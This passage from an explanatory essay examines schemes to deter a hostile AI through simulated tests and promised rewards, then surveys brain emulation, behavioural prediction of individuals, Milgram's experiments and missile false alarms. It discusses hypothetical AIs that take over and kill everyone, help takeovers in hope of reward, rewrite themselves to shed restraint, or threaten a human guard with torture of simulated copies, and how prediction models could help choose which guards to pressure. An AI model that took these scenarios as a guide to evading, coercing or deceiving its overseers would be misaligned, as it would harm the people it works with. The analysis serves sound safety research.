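Soares expects an AI to recognize the real world when it gets there, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. The AI might check by solving problems that take a great deal of computation, as the engineer could try to. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that use today's technology, but his simulators would have a large part of the universe to work with and would only need to deceive a young AI just clever enough to take over. If computers weren't good enough, the simulators could use real planets under a fake sky.

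The AI must also bind itself before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real. If it investigates first, the simulators treat that as a refusal. Investigating is therefore safe only if the world is real, so the AI faces the same gamble, with the same threshold of about 9%.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes hypothetical simulators who delete the evidence of an outside world from mathematics and logic themselves. It is hard to see how anyone could change what follows from the rules of arithmetic. Interfering with the AI's reasoning seems more feasible, and Matolcsi suggests altering its estimate of humanity's chances, though he isn't sure this would be ethical.

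If the simulators refused on ethical grounds to create conscious AIs, any conscious AI would know that its world was real. Matolcsi would therefore simulate conscious AIs, but make sure they ended up glad to exist. He would not create an AI that was bound to be miserable, and he accepts that such an AI in the real world could work out that its world was real and kill everyone.

These simulations would also contain people, or something that behaved like them. If they were conscious, most of the people who ever lived through the arrival of powerful AI might be living in a test meant for an AI. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or beings without experiences, so your being conscious is some evidence that you are not in such a test. If an AI could tell these substitutes from conscious people, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make them grateful to have lived.

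### Whether anyone would pay

The planets have to come from worlds where people succeeded. Soares and Matolcsi discuss these worlds as branches of reality in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Soares points out that giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean expecting it to succeed in 20% of branches, just as you could be 20% confident that a number is prime without thinking it is prime in 20% of branches.

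Whether humanity succeeds may already be almost settled. If humanity is heading for failure and success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the successful branches have only about one part in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> of the total weight. Soares estimates that even if the survivors in those branches traded away everything they had, they could hardly secure a single star for the people in the failed branches.

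Matolcsi finds such long odds implausible, because a war or an unexpected political decision could change the outcome within a few years. He would also count civilizations that split off from ours up to 200 years ago, if they were similar enough to think of the same scheme. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough. But the earlier the split, the more lost worlds the survivors have to choose from, and the less reason they have to care about ours in particular.

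The AI might also give up more than one planet by sparing the Earth, because doing so could slow its expansion into space. Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one hundred-millionth. He thinks people would willingly give up that much to save their families. But if humanity's chance of success were only one in a billion, even promising the AI everything humanity would own couldn't make up for a loss of that size.

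The survivors might also break the promise once they were no longer in danger. Anyone who wants as much happiness as possible would have reason not to give away ten planets to save one. One commenter compared the survivors to an adult who, as a child, had promised to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi concedes that nothing he says now can bind his future self, though he expects to keep his word, and only a few of the survivors would have to feel the same way. Even if half of the simulators cheated the AI after it had done its part, the reward would be worth five planets on average, and the credence the AI needed would rise from about 9% to about 17%.

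### Rival simulators

A hostile AI that had won could run simulations of its own and reward young AIs for wiping people out. This would start something like the brain race between Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force. Matolcsi replies that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, but people who want to save their families might give up ten.

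The reply is weaker if the AI only wants to survive. Such an AI could conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live, whatever the copy did. This is close to Nelson's worry about an AI that copies itself. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about it, but sparing people would still be a sensible precaution that takes few of the AI's resources, since it might be in a simulation run by humans rather than by an AI like itself.

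Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to people rather than, say, for building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the beings most likely to simulate the Earth at this point in its history are its own descendants, who would have the strongest reason to care. The possible rewards for kindness and cruelty are therefore unlikely to cancel out exactly, but this argument doesn't show which would be larger.

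An AI that takes possible simulators seriously might also obey simulators who are hostile to humanity. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) tells a story in which an AI does this, mostly because it thinks in probabilities rather than expected values. An AI that reasons this way can end up serving whoever runs the most simulations, even when little is at stake in them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* speculates that some AIs might help with a takeover because they expect later AIs to reward them.

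### Threats and offers

A threat leaves you worse off if you refuse than if the other side had left you alone, whereas you lose nothing by turning down an offer. Matolcsi regards his proposal as an offer because a simulated AI wouldn't exist without the scheme, and he intends even an AI that refuses to be glad that it existed.

Nelson's scheme is harder to classify as an offer or a threat. Without Alice's promise, the hostile AI gets 1 if Bob wins and never exists if Alice wins. With the promise, a ruthless AI still gets 1 if Bob wins, but if Alice wins, it exists for a while before her AI switches it off. If it considers this no worse than never existing, the promise has taken nothing from it and has given it the chance to get 0.999 in both cases by showing restraint. The promise is therefore an offer to that AI, but it is a threat to an AI that considers being switched off worse than never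 existing.

An offer isn't automatically more credible than a threat, because an offer that works has to be honored, while a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. After the AI has spared everyone, the simulators may be tempted to keep the planets they offered it.

An AI can benefit from a policy of refusing threats, but it has no reason to refuse good offers, since it would only lose the planets it was offered. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would ignore threats even from people determined to carry them out. Matolcsi accepts that Soares may be right, and objects to threatening AIs on moral grounds in any case.

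An AI might try to commit in advance to ignoring threats from simulators. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that the usual argument for such commitments applies when they causally influence what others predict. A hostile AI that has taken over the real world can't influence people in a branch where it lost. It therefore gains nothing by committing to ignore their threats if it follows causal decision theory, but an AI that follows functional decision theory may refuse to give in anyway, because anyone who simulates it will be dealing with the same reasoning.

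Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that only wanted to survive. Its simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. If handing over power would lower its chance of surviving in the real world from 100% to 99%, it should prefer doing so to harming people as long as it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 1.3%. An AI that already exists and wants to go on existing may well see this as a threat, although a 25% chance of survival is better than never having existed.

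### Simulation Theology

Habdank proposes giving an AI a worldview, called Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation for training human minds, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds before using them in the real one. If people died out, or if an AI controlled them so tightly that they no longer made their own choices, the training would be worthless. Whoever runs the simulation might then shut it down, which would also end the AI.

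Let *p* be the AI's credence in this worldview, *q* the probability that a harmful plan would make the simulator intervene or end the simulation, *L* the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and *G* what it would gain from the plan. The AI should give up the plan when

*pqL* > *G*.

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, the AI would have to value the simulation's survival more than 1,000 times as much as the gain. Habdank argues that the AI can't calculate *q*, because it can't tell how much harm the simulator will tolerate, and should therefore do no harm. But Habdank also accepts that, on this worldview, the simulator has tolerated all the harm in human history, which is some evidence that *q* is small for anything short of a catastrophe.

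The AI might also have little reason to believe the worldview. Habdank insists on telling it that this is an untested hypothesis, and that people chose the central claim because it would deter the AI from harming them. Nelson's and Matolcsi's AIs at least have evidence that some people intend to run the simulations. And since engineers simulate worlds mostly to train machines, an AI might find it more natural to suppose that it was the one being trained and that people were part of the simulated environment.

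Habdank wants the AI to value human flourishing as the purpose of the world, with deterrence as a backup. The paper draws on evidence that AI models behave better when they think someone is testing them, but it reports no test of Simulation Theology itself, and Habdank had not trained a model on it. The proposed experiment would compare the full worldview with its separate parts, an irrelevant worldview of similar length, and the same rules of conduct without the story. If the rules alone worked as well, Habdank would prefer them.

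### How an AI's position differs from the engineer's

An AI has better grounds than the engineer to suspect that it is in a test. It knows that it is software and that anyone with its code can run it again, whereas he can reasonably doubt that anyone can copy him.

The engineer also has much more to lose by giving in, because he or she has to release something that might kill everyone, while Matolcsi's AI has to leave one planet alone.

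But the engineer is facing an AI that may be able to simulate him now. The people who want to deter a hostile AI can't simulate its world, so they have to rely on descendants who may never exist and might not have the AI's code. Soares objects that these descendants would struggle to work out which of many possible AIs had killed their counterparts and what it had wanted. Matolcsi suggests that the descendants simulate the development of many different AIs and reward each one with whatever it values.

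The AI's greater intelligence might help people make a believable promise. Nelson's AI can predict people better than they can predict one another, so it would know whether Alice meant what she said. Being predictable would let her commit herself, as in the simulation games. The AI's intelligence would help less with distant descendants, whose values it would have to guess.

Punishment may also have less effect on an AI. The engineer fears torture because he would be the one to suffer it. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the real world doesn't have that reason to care what happens to it in a simulation, so the simulators have to offer it something in the real world. If it believes they will, its simulated copies want the same thing as the original, whereas the engineer's copies might put their own safety first.

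An AI may also be able to rewrite itself. Matolcsi's scheme requires this ability, because the AI must commit permanently to sparing people. But the AI could first use the same ability to remove any concern about simulators.

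## Estimates and experiments: how closely machines can model a person

Anyone with an AI's code can copy it, but nobody has such code for the engineer. To emulate him, a machine would need enough computing power to run a human brain and enough information about his particular brain. The largest data centres may already have the computing power, but obtaining the information is much further away. A behavioural model needs far less of both, and researchers have tested how well such models predict real people.

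### How much computation a brain needs

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives two estimates of how many operations per second a computer would need to simulate a human brain. The first scales up from the retinal tissue that sharpens contrast, whose function engineers had already reproduced on a computer, and gives about 10<sup>14</sup>. The second multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often signals cross them, and gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. At these rates, simulating the minds of everyone in human history would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations, while simulating one mind for ten minutes would take about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

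For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Carlsmith gives the most weight to one that also counts signals. If 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and modelling each one takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Another method estimates a rough upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

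These figures are for doing what a human brain can do, given the right software. Emulating a particular person's brain may take more, because the emulation has to reproduce the causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation would need about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second to reproduce only when each neuron fires, and about 10<sup>22</sup> to also reproduce the electrical activity inside each neuron.

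For comparison, the largest current data centres draw about one gigawatt. If an AI chip performs 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and draws two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, a one-gigawatt data centre has 500,000 chips and performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

| Assumption about the brain | Operations per second | Brains per chip | Brains per data centre |
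|---|---|---|---|
| Counting signals, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 200 | 100 million |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 20 | 10 million |
| More likely than not enough to match its abilities | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 | 1 million |
| Counting signals, high end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1/50 | 10,000 |
| Emulating when each neuron fires | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1/500 | 1,000 |
| Emulating electrical activity inside each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/5,000,000 | 1/10 |

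On the middle estimate, an AI with a whole data centre to itself would have the raw computing power to run the engineer's million copies at normal speed. Torturing each of them for a thousand years would therefore occupy the data centre for a thousand years.

Memory limits lower these numbers a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one person would take roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and the whole data centre would hold between 55 and 110 people. It could hold more copies of one man if they shared a record of his wiring, but each copy would need its own record of anything he learned after the copying. A computer with eight of these chips, which might fit in the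 engineer's guarded room, has enough memory to simulate a mouse's brain.

### What a scan would have to capture

Researchers have used large clusters of chips to simulate networks of simplified neurons approaching the scale of a human brain. None of these simulations models a particular person, because nobody has a map of a whole human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better emulations.

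A scan would have to record which neurons connect to which, how strong each connection is, and whether it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. It would also have to identify cell types and show how the connections change with experience. Chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole circuits behave, and cells other than neurons may matter too. Nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation could leave out.

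A wiring map supplies only part of this. In 2013 the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what else a useful model would need, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits the neuron it reaches. More than a decade later, maps of the fly brain still lacked that basic information, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Modellers can fill some of the gaps by recording neural activity, but they have to do that while the animal is alive and map its wiring after it dies. Very few datasets include both from the same animal.

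The table shows roughly how far this work had got by late 2026.

| Animal | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Some behaviour in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Walking and grooming, without new memories |
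| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, almost all unchecked | Tiny samples from patients | Human-sized networks that match no one's brain |

The largest complete map covers the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which have more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the map as the result of a decade's work. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and they say that modelling it remains out of reach.

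Emulation has also come furthest with flies. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes an earlier simulation of a whole fly brain, which had simplified neurons and no body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected 139,255 simulated neurons to a simulated body, and the fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the simulated fly can't form memories because its connections never change. A human emulation with the same defect might remember the engineer's childhood but forget the start of a long conversation by the end.

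Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At $1, a human brain would take $86 billion to map.

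Imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, according to a Wellcome Trust estimate cited by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Having people check the resulting map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, although better software has since reduced the need for checking. Images of a human brain in similar detail would fill at least two billion terabytes. The best compression reported so far, which shrinks such data by a factor of up to 128, would reduce that to about 16 million terabytes.

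All these maps come from dead tissue. If scanning always requires dead tissue, an AI would have to kill the engineer to copy him, and he could then no longer let it out. Such a scan would work for the version of Roko's basilisk that punishes copies of the dead, but not for Armstrong's puzzle.

Methods that work on living brains capture much less. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by the San Francisco company Exin. Over three nights, Claude Opus 5 chose sights and sounds for a mouse in a virtual-reality chamber while reading its brain waves, muscle signals and movements. Claude predicted the mouse's response before each trial and corrected its model afterwards, running 2,185 trials on the third night. The predictions improved each night, but the company's chief executive said that individual responses and unfamiliar stimuli were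 still very hard to predict. The company calls the result a digital twin, though in the terms used here it is a behavioural model.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a much larger plan for people. Over five years, scientists at Stanford intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers and train an AI model on it. That is about 140 hours per person, far more than most studies collect. But the two imaging methods measure blood flow and magnetic fields outside the head, and neither can pick out individual neurons. A model trained on this data might predict patterns of brain activity well without capturing how anyone's neurons are connected.

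### What a conversation reveals

The engineer's AI has only a text channel and no scanner, so it has as little information as the model trained on a diary. An obvious objection to Armstrong's puzzle is that no amount of intelligence could make up for the missing information.

A rough calculation supports the objection. The human brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so recording just one bit about each would take 10<sup>14</sup> bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so a two-hour interview in which someone speaks 6,500 words yields around 40,000 bits, less than one part in two billion of what the AI would need.

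The AI wouldn't have to learn everything from the conversation, because human brains have a lot in common. It could start from a general model of a person and look only for what makes the engineer different. Many of his synapses may also have no noticeable effect on who he is. All this could reduce the gap enormously, but the AI still wouldn't know what his grandmother's kitchen looked like if he had never mentioned it. Countless possible people could have written the same messages. If the AI emulated one of them, it would create someone who talks like the engineer but remembers a different kitchen, and Elga's principle would give the engineer no reason to think he was that person.

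An AI could learn more about him from other sources, such as his emails, medical records and photographs. It could also threaten to copy him later, after it had escaped and built better scanners. But an AI that could escape without his help would have less need to threaten him.

### Whether quantum physics forbids exact copies

Aaronson raises a more basic obstacle in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it. If a person's choices sometimes depend on such quantum details in his brain, nobody could learn enough about him to build a copy that reliably made the same choices.

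Aaronson offers this as a possibility that physics leaves open. Whether it is true depends on how closely the brain resembles a digital computer. A computer's output depends on its ones and zeros, and the jostling of individual atoms almost never affects it. Nobody has shown that atomic detail matters so little in the brain. A chance event among a few molecules could determine whether a channel in a neuron opens, and so whether the neuron fires and eventually what the person says.

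A common reply is that the brain is warm and noisy, so these details matter no more than random noise. An emulation could generate its own noise. It would not always make the same choices as the original person, but he might also choose differently if he could relive the same minute.

The suggestion gives the engineer more reason to doubt the AI's predictions than its threat. A copy with his memories, reading the same message, could wonder whether he was the original even if the two later gave different answers. Someone who agreed with Aaronson might answer that a copy without the quantum details might not have the engineer's experiences, or any at all, though no experiment has settled this.

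### Predicting one person's answers

Behavioural models avoid all these obstacles, but they are easy to overrate. The General Social Survey is a long-running American survey of attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family. On 150 of its core questions, a program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, using no information about individuals.

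Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to model 1,052 American adults more closely. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

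In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict.

| | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey: answers correct | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
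| Personality: average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games: average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the social survey, adding the interview and surveys closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a guess based on demographics and the consistency of the person's own answers. A smaller model that also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. Much of the benefit came from a small amount of material. With the interview alone, Claude got 69.4% of the answers right, and 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed four fifths of the transcript.

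The games are closer to the engineer's situation because the players had something to lose. The extra information didn't improve predictions in the games, and predicting the average choice for everyone was just as accurate. The simulated players were too rational, choosing the more profitable option more often than people did. Someone can talk for two hours about his values without revealing what he will do when money is at stake, let alone when he is threatened with torture.

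An earlier, more discouraging set of experiments used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models that used these answers were about 72% accurate on questions they hadn't been given, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they retake the survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that nobody had compared these models, known as digital twins, with a simple guess based on demographics.

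They made that comparison in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article. Of the original participants they invited back, 1,784 took part. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

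| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than random answers score. Hundreds of a person's own answers made predictions almost no more accurate than a guess based on demographics. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

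The twins were more useful for estimating averages. Their average answer typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so it was roughly as accurate as the average answer of ten people chosen at random. This might help a company estimate how customers will respond to a new advert on average, but it would learn little about how any one customer will react.

Park and colleagues got better results partly because many of their questions covered subjects that came up in the interviews, and probably also because they used a newer model. They repeated one of the tests that the digital twins had failed, which checks whether a simulation resembles the person it is based on or just a generic person. When the simulation had only demographics, its answers matched the generic person's 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. When it had the interview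 and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%, so a language model can capture something individual about a person if it has the right material.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Many models predicted typical scores for everyone, which kept their average error low but made them inaccurate for unusual people. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

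### Centaur and its critics

The best-known attempt to predict behaviour in experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices, and trained Meta's language model Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

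The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose records they had left out of training. It beat specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialized models and 56% for Llama without the training. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option to a choice between two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

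The paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, and most critics attack this claim. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in a *Science* news article that it could recall far more digits than a person can and react at superhuman speed.

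Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four of the tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models, even when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four tasks. It did better with the full text, so it was using some of the information there, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as how often people repeat or switch.

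Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could come close to Centaur on one of its central tasks without being trained on that task, if they could look up a description of it. They argue that a model's behaving like people is no evidence that it works as people do, just as flying is no evidence that an aeroplane flaps its wings. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

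These objections matter a great deal to psychologists, who want to explain behaviour, but they would matter much less to an AI that only needed to predict whether the engineer would give in. If people's past choices are enough to predict their next ones, the AI doesn't need to understand why people make them.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by many of the same researchers, tested language models on almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Telling the models a participant's age, sex, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's choices. This fits the results of the economic games, where interviews didn't help either.

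The study also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The gap has widened in newer models, perhaps because developers train them to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. An AI could get around this by using a separate model to predict people. Centaur, a model trained on human choices, predicted behaviour better than ordinary models, even in tasks absent from its training data.

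Predicting individuals and reproducing the spread of answers in a population are also partly separate skills. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that leading general-purpose models were best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at reproducing the spread. Additional training improved both skills in the same model, so there is no obvious reason an AI couldn't be good at both.

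### What prediction is worth to a threatener

Even a weak prediction can help an AI that can choose among many targets. Suppose 1,000 people guard AIs and 100 of them would give in to a threat. If an AI picks 100 people at random, it can expect ten of them to give in. Suppose it instead picks the 100 people ranked highest by a model whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with willingness to give in, about what the digital twins achieved. If scores and willingness both follow a bell curve, about 17 of those 100 would give in. With a correlation of 0.5, about 32 would.

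The AI could use the same model to compare versions of its message before sending one. The experiments don't show how well this would work, because nobody in them had to respond to a serious threat, and interviews were useless as a guide once even small sums of money were involved.

None of these results gives the engineer a reason to think he is a copy. If the AI correctly predicts his views on religion or whether he would share a prize with a stranger, it may be relying on what people like him usually say and do. Even a much better behavioural model would have no experiences. He would learn more from the test with 20 names he has never mentioned.

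## Observations and surveys: how people and AI models behave when they may be in a test

As far as anyone knows, nobody has been in a simulated test like the one the engineer fears, but some real cases are partly similar. Psychologists have put people in staged situations that some of them saw through, and staff in missile warning centres have had to decide within minutes whether an apparent attack was real or an exercise. Developers routinely test AI models, and the models sometimes conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they are in a test. Surveys also show which premises of the argument philosophers accept.

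### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer. The learner was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, according to Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, two thirds of the participants went on to the highest voltage, even after the learner had complained of heart problems and stopped screaming.

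This shows a frightening willingness to obey, but only if the participants thought the shocks were real. In a questionnaire Milgram sent them about a year later, about three quarters said they had believed they were giving painful shocks, and about a fifth said they had had serious doubts. When another psychologist, David Rosenhan, repeated the experiment, an interviewer pressed participants on whether they had been fooled. Independent judges decided that 60% had fully accepted the situation as genuine. So roughly a quarter to two fifths of participants were not fully convinced, even though the scene was carefully staged.

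In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata to examine how belief was related to obedience. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 190 times. In *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, Dolan (2019) reports that Perry's team used 656 questionnaires and that 56% of the participants refused at some point to continue. Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

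Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree in their Scientific American article. They also reanalysed Milgram's data and found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They ask why participants would have been so distressed if they knew the shocks were fake. Milgram had found that leaving out the doubters made little difference to obedience. In one version, 58% of those who had accepted the deception still obeyed to the end. The disagreement may come partly from how the two sides divide participants. Perry and colleagues compare people who fully believed with everyone else, while Milgram counted people with some doubts as believers if they thought the shocks were probably real.

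It is also unclear whether participants doubted the shocks before they obeyed or only afterwards. Milgram pointed out that someone who had pressed the last switch had a motive to say later that he had never believed in the shocks. Interviews recorded straight after the experiment have the same weakness. The Psychologist describes a study in which Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 of them. Of the 46 participants who had gone to the highest voltage, 72% said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed, and just under 60% said they had been following instructions. The 72% could have believed in the shocks and still thought the learner would be fine, because the experimenter had told them that the shocks might hurt but would do no permanent damage.

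Milgram's participants doubted whether another man was suffering, but they had no reason to doubt that they themselves were real volunteers. Their situation therefore most resembles the first part of Armstrong's puzzle, in which the copies are only hostages. If Perry and colleagues are right, an engineer who suspects that the hostages are fake will be more willing to let them suffer, and the AI's threat will be weaker.

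Suspicion alone didn't justify continuing, however. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the shocks were real still had a strong reason to stop, because a memory study is hardly worth that risk of torturing a man with a heart complaint. Some participants may have treated "probably fake" as "fake". An engineer who did the same would ignore a 0.1% chance of being a copy, however many years of torture the AI threatened.

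### Alarms that turned out to be exercises

Staff in missile warning centres are closer to the engineer in one respect, because they sometimes have to respond to a test that somebody has deliberately made to look real.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely reported a massive Soviet attack. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who accidentally put a war-games tape into part of the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician with a training tape, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* suggests the cause was routine testing of an overworked computer. GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded that test data had entered the operational system by mistake.

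The system automatically passed the warning to other command centres, where staff saw what looked like an attack and didn't know that it came from an exercise. They found out by checking equipment that the exercise hadn't affected. Satellites should have detected the heat of the missiles' engines, and ground radars should then have tracked the missiles, but neither was reporting anything. Newspapers at the time said the alarm lasted about six minutes.

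The best-known story about the alarm concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In the version quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), his assistant William Odom phoned him in the middle of the night to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Another account puts the alarm at 8:50 in the morning, which is hard to reconcile with a night call. Brzezinski may have been remembering a different false alarm, since NORAD had two more in June 1980.

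The second case was in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, when phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) set out the events for the Federal Communications Commission. The state's emergency agency had been running drills without telling its warning officers in advance. At 8:05 a.m., as the day shift took over, the night supervisor phoned the new officers, pretending to be the US Pacific Command, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but had "this is not a drill" in the middle. The day supervisor had misunderstood who was taking part and wasn't there to watch.

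Three officers heard the recording. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. Other officers in the room knew that it was an exercise. At 8:07 the officer at the terminal picked the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. A minute later his phone sounded the alarm, which was the first sign to anyone in the room that the alert had gone out to the public.

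The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and Pacific Command already knew there had been no launch. The public waited longer. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and sent one to phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. (The governor couldn't pass on the news on Twitter until 8:24, because he didn't know his password.)

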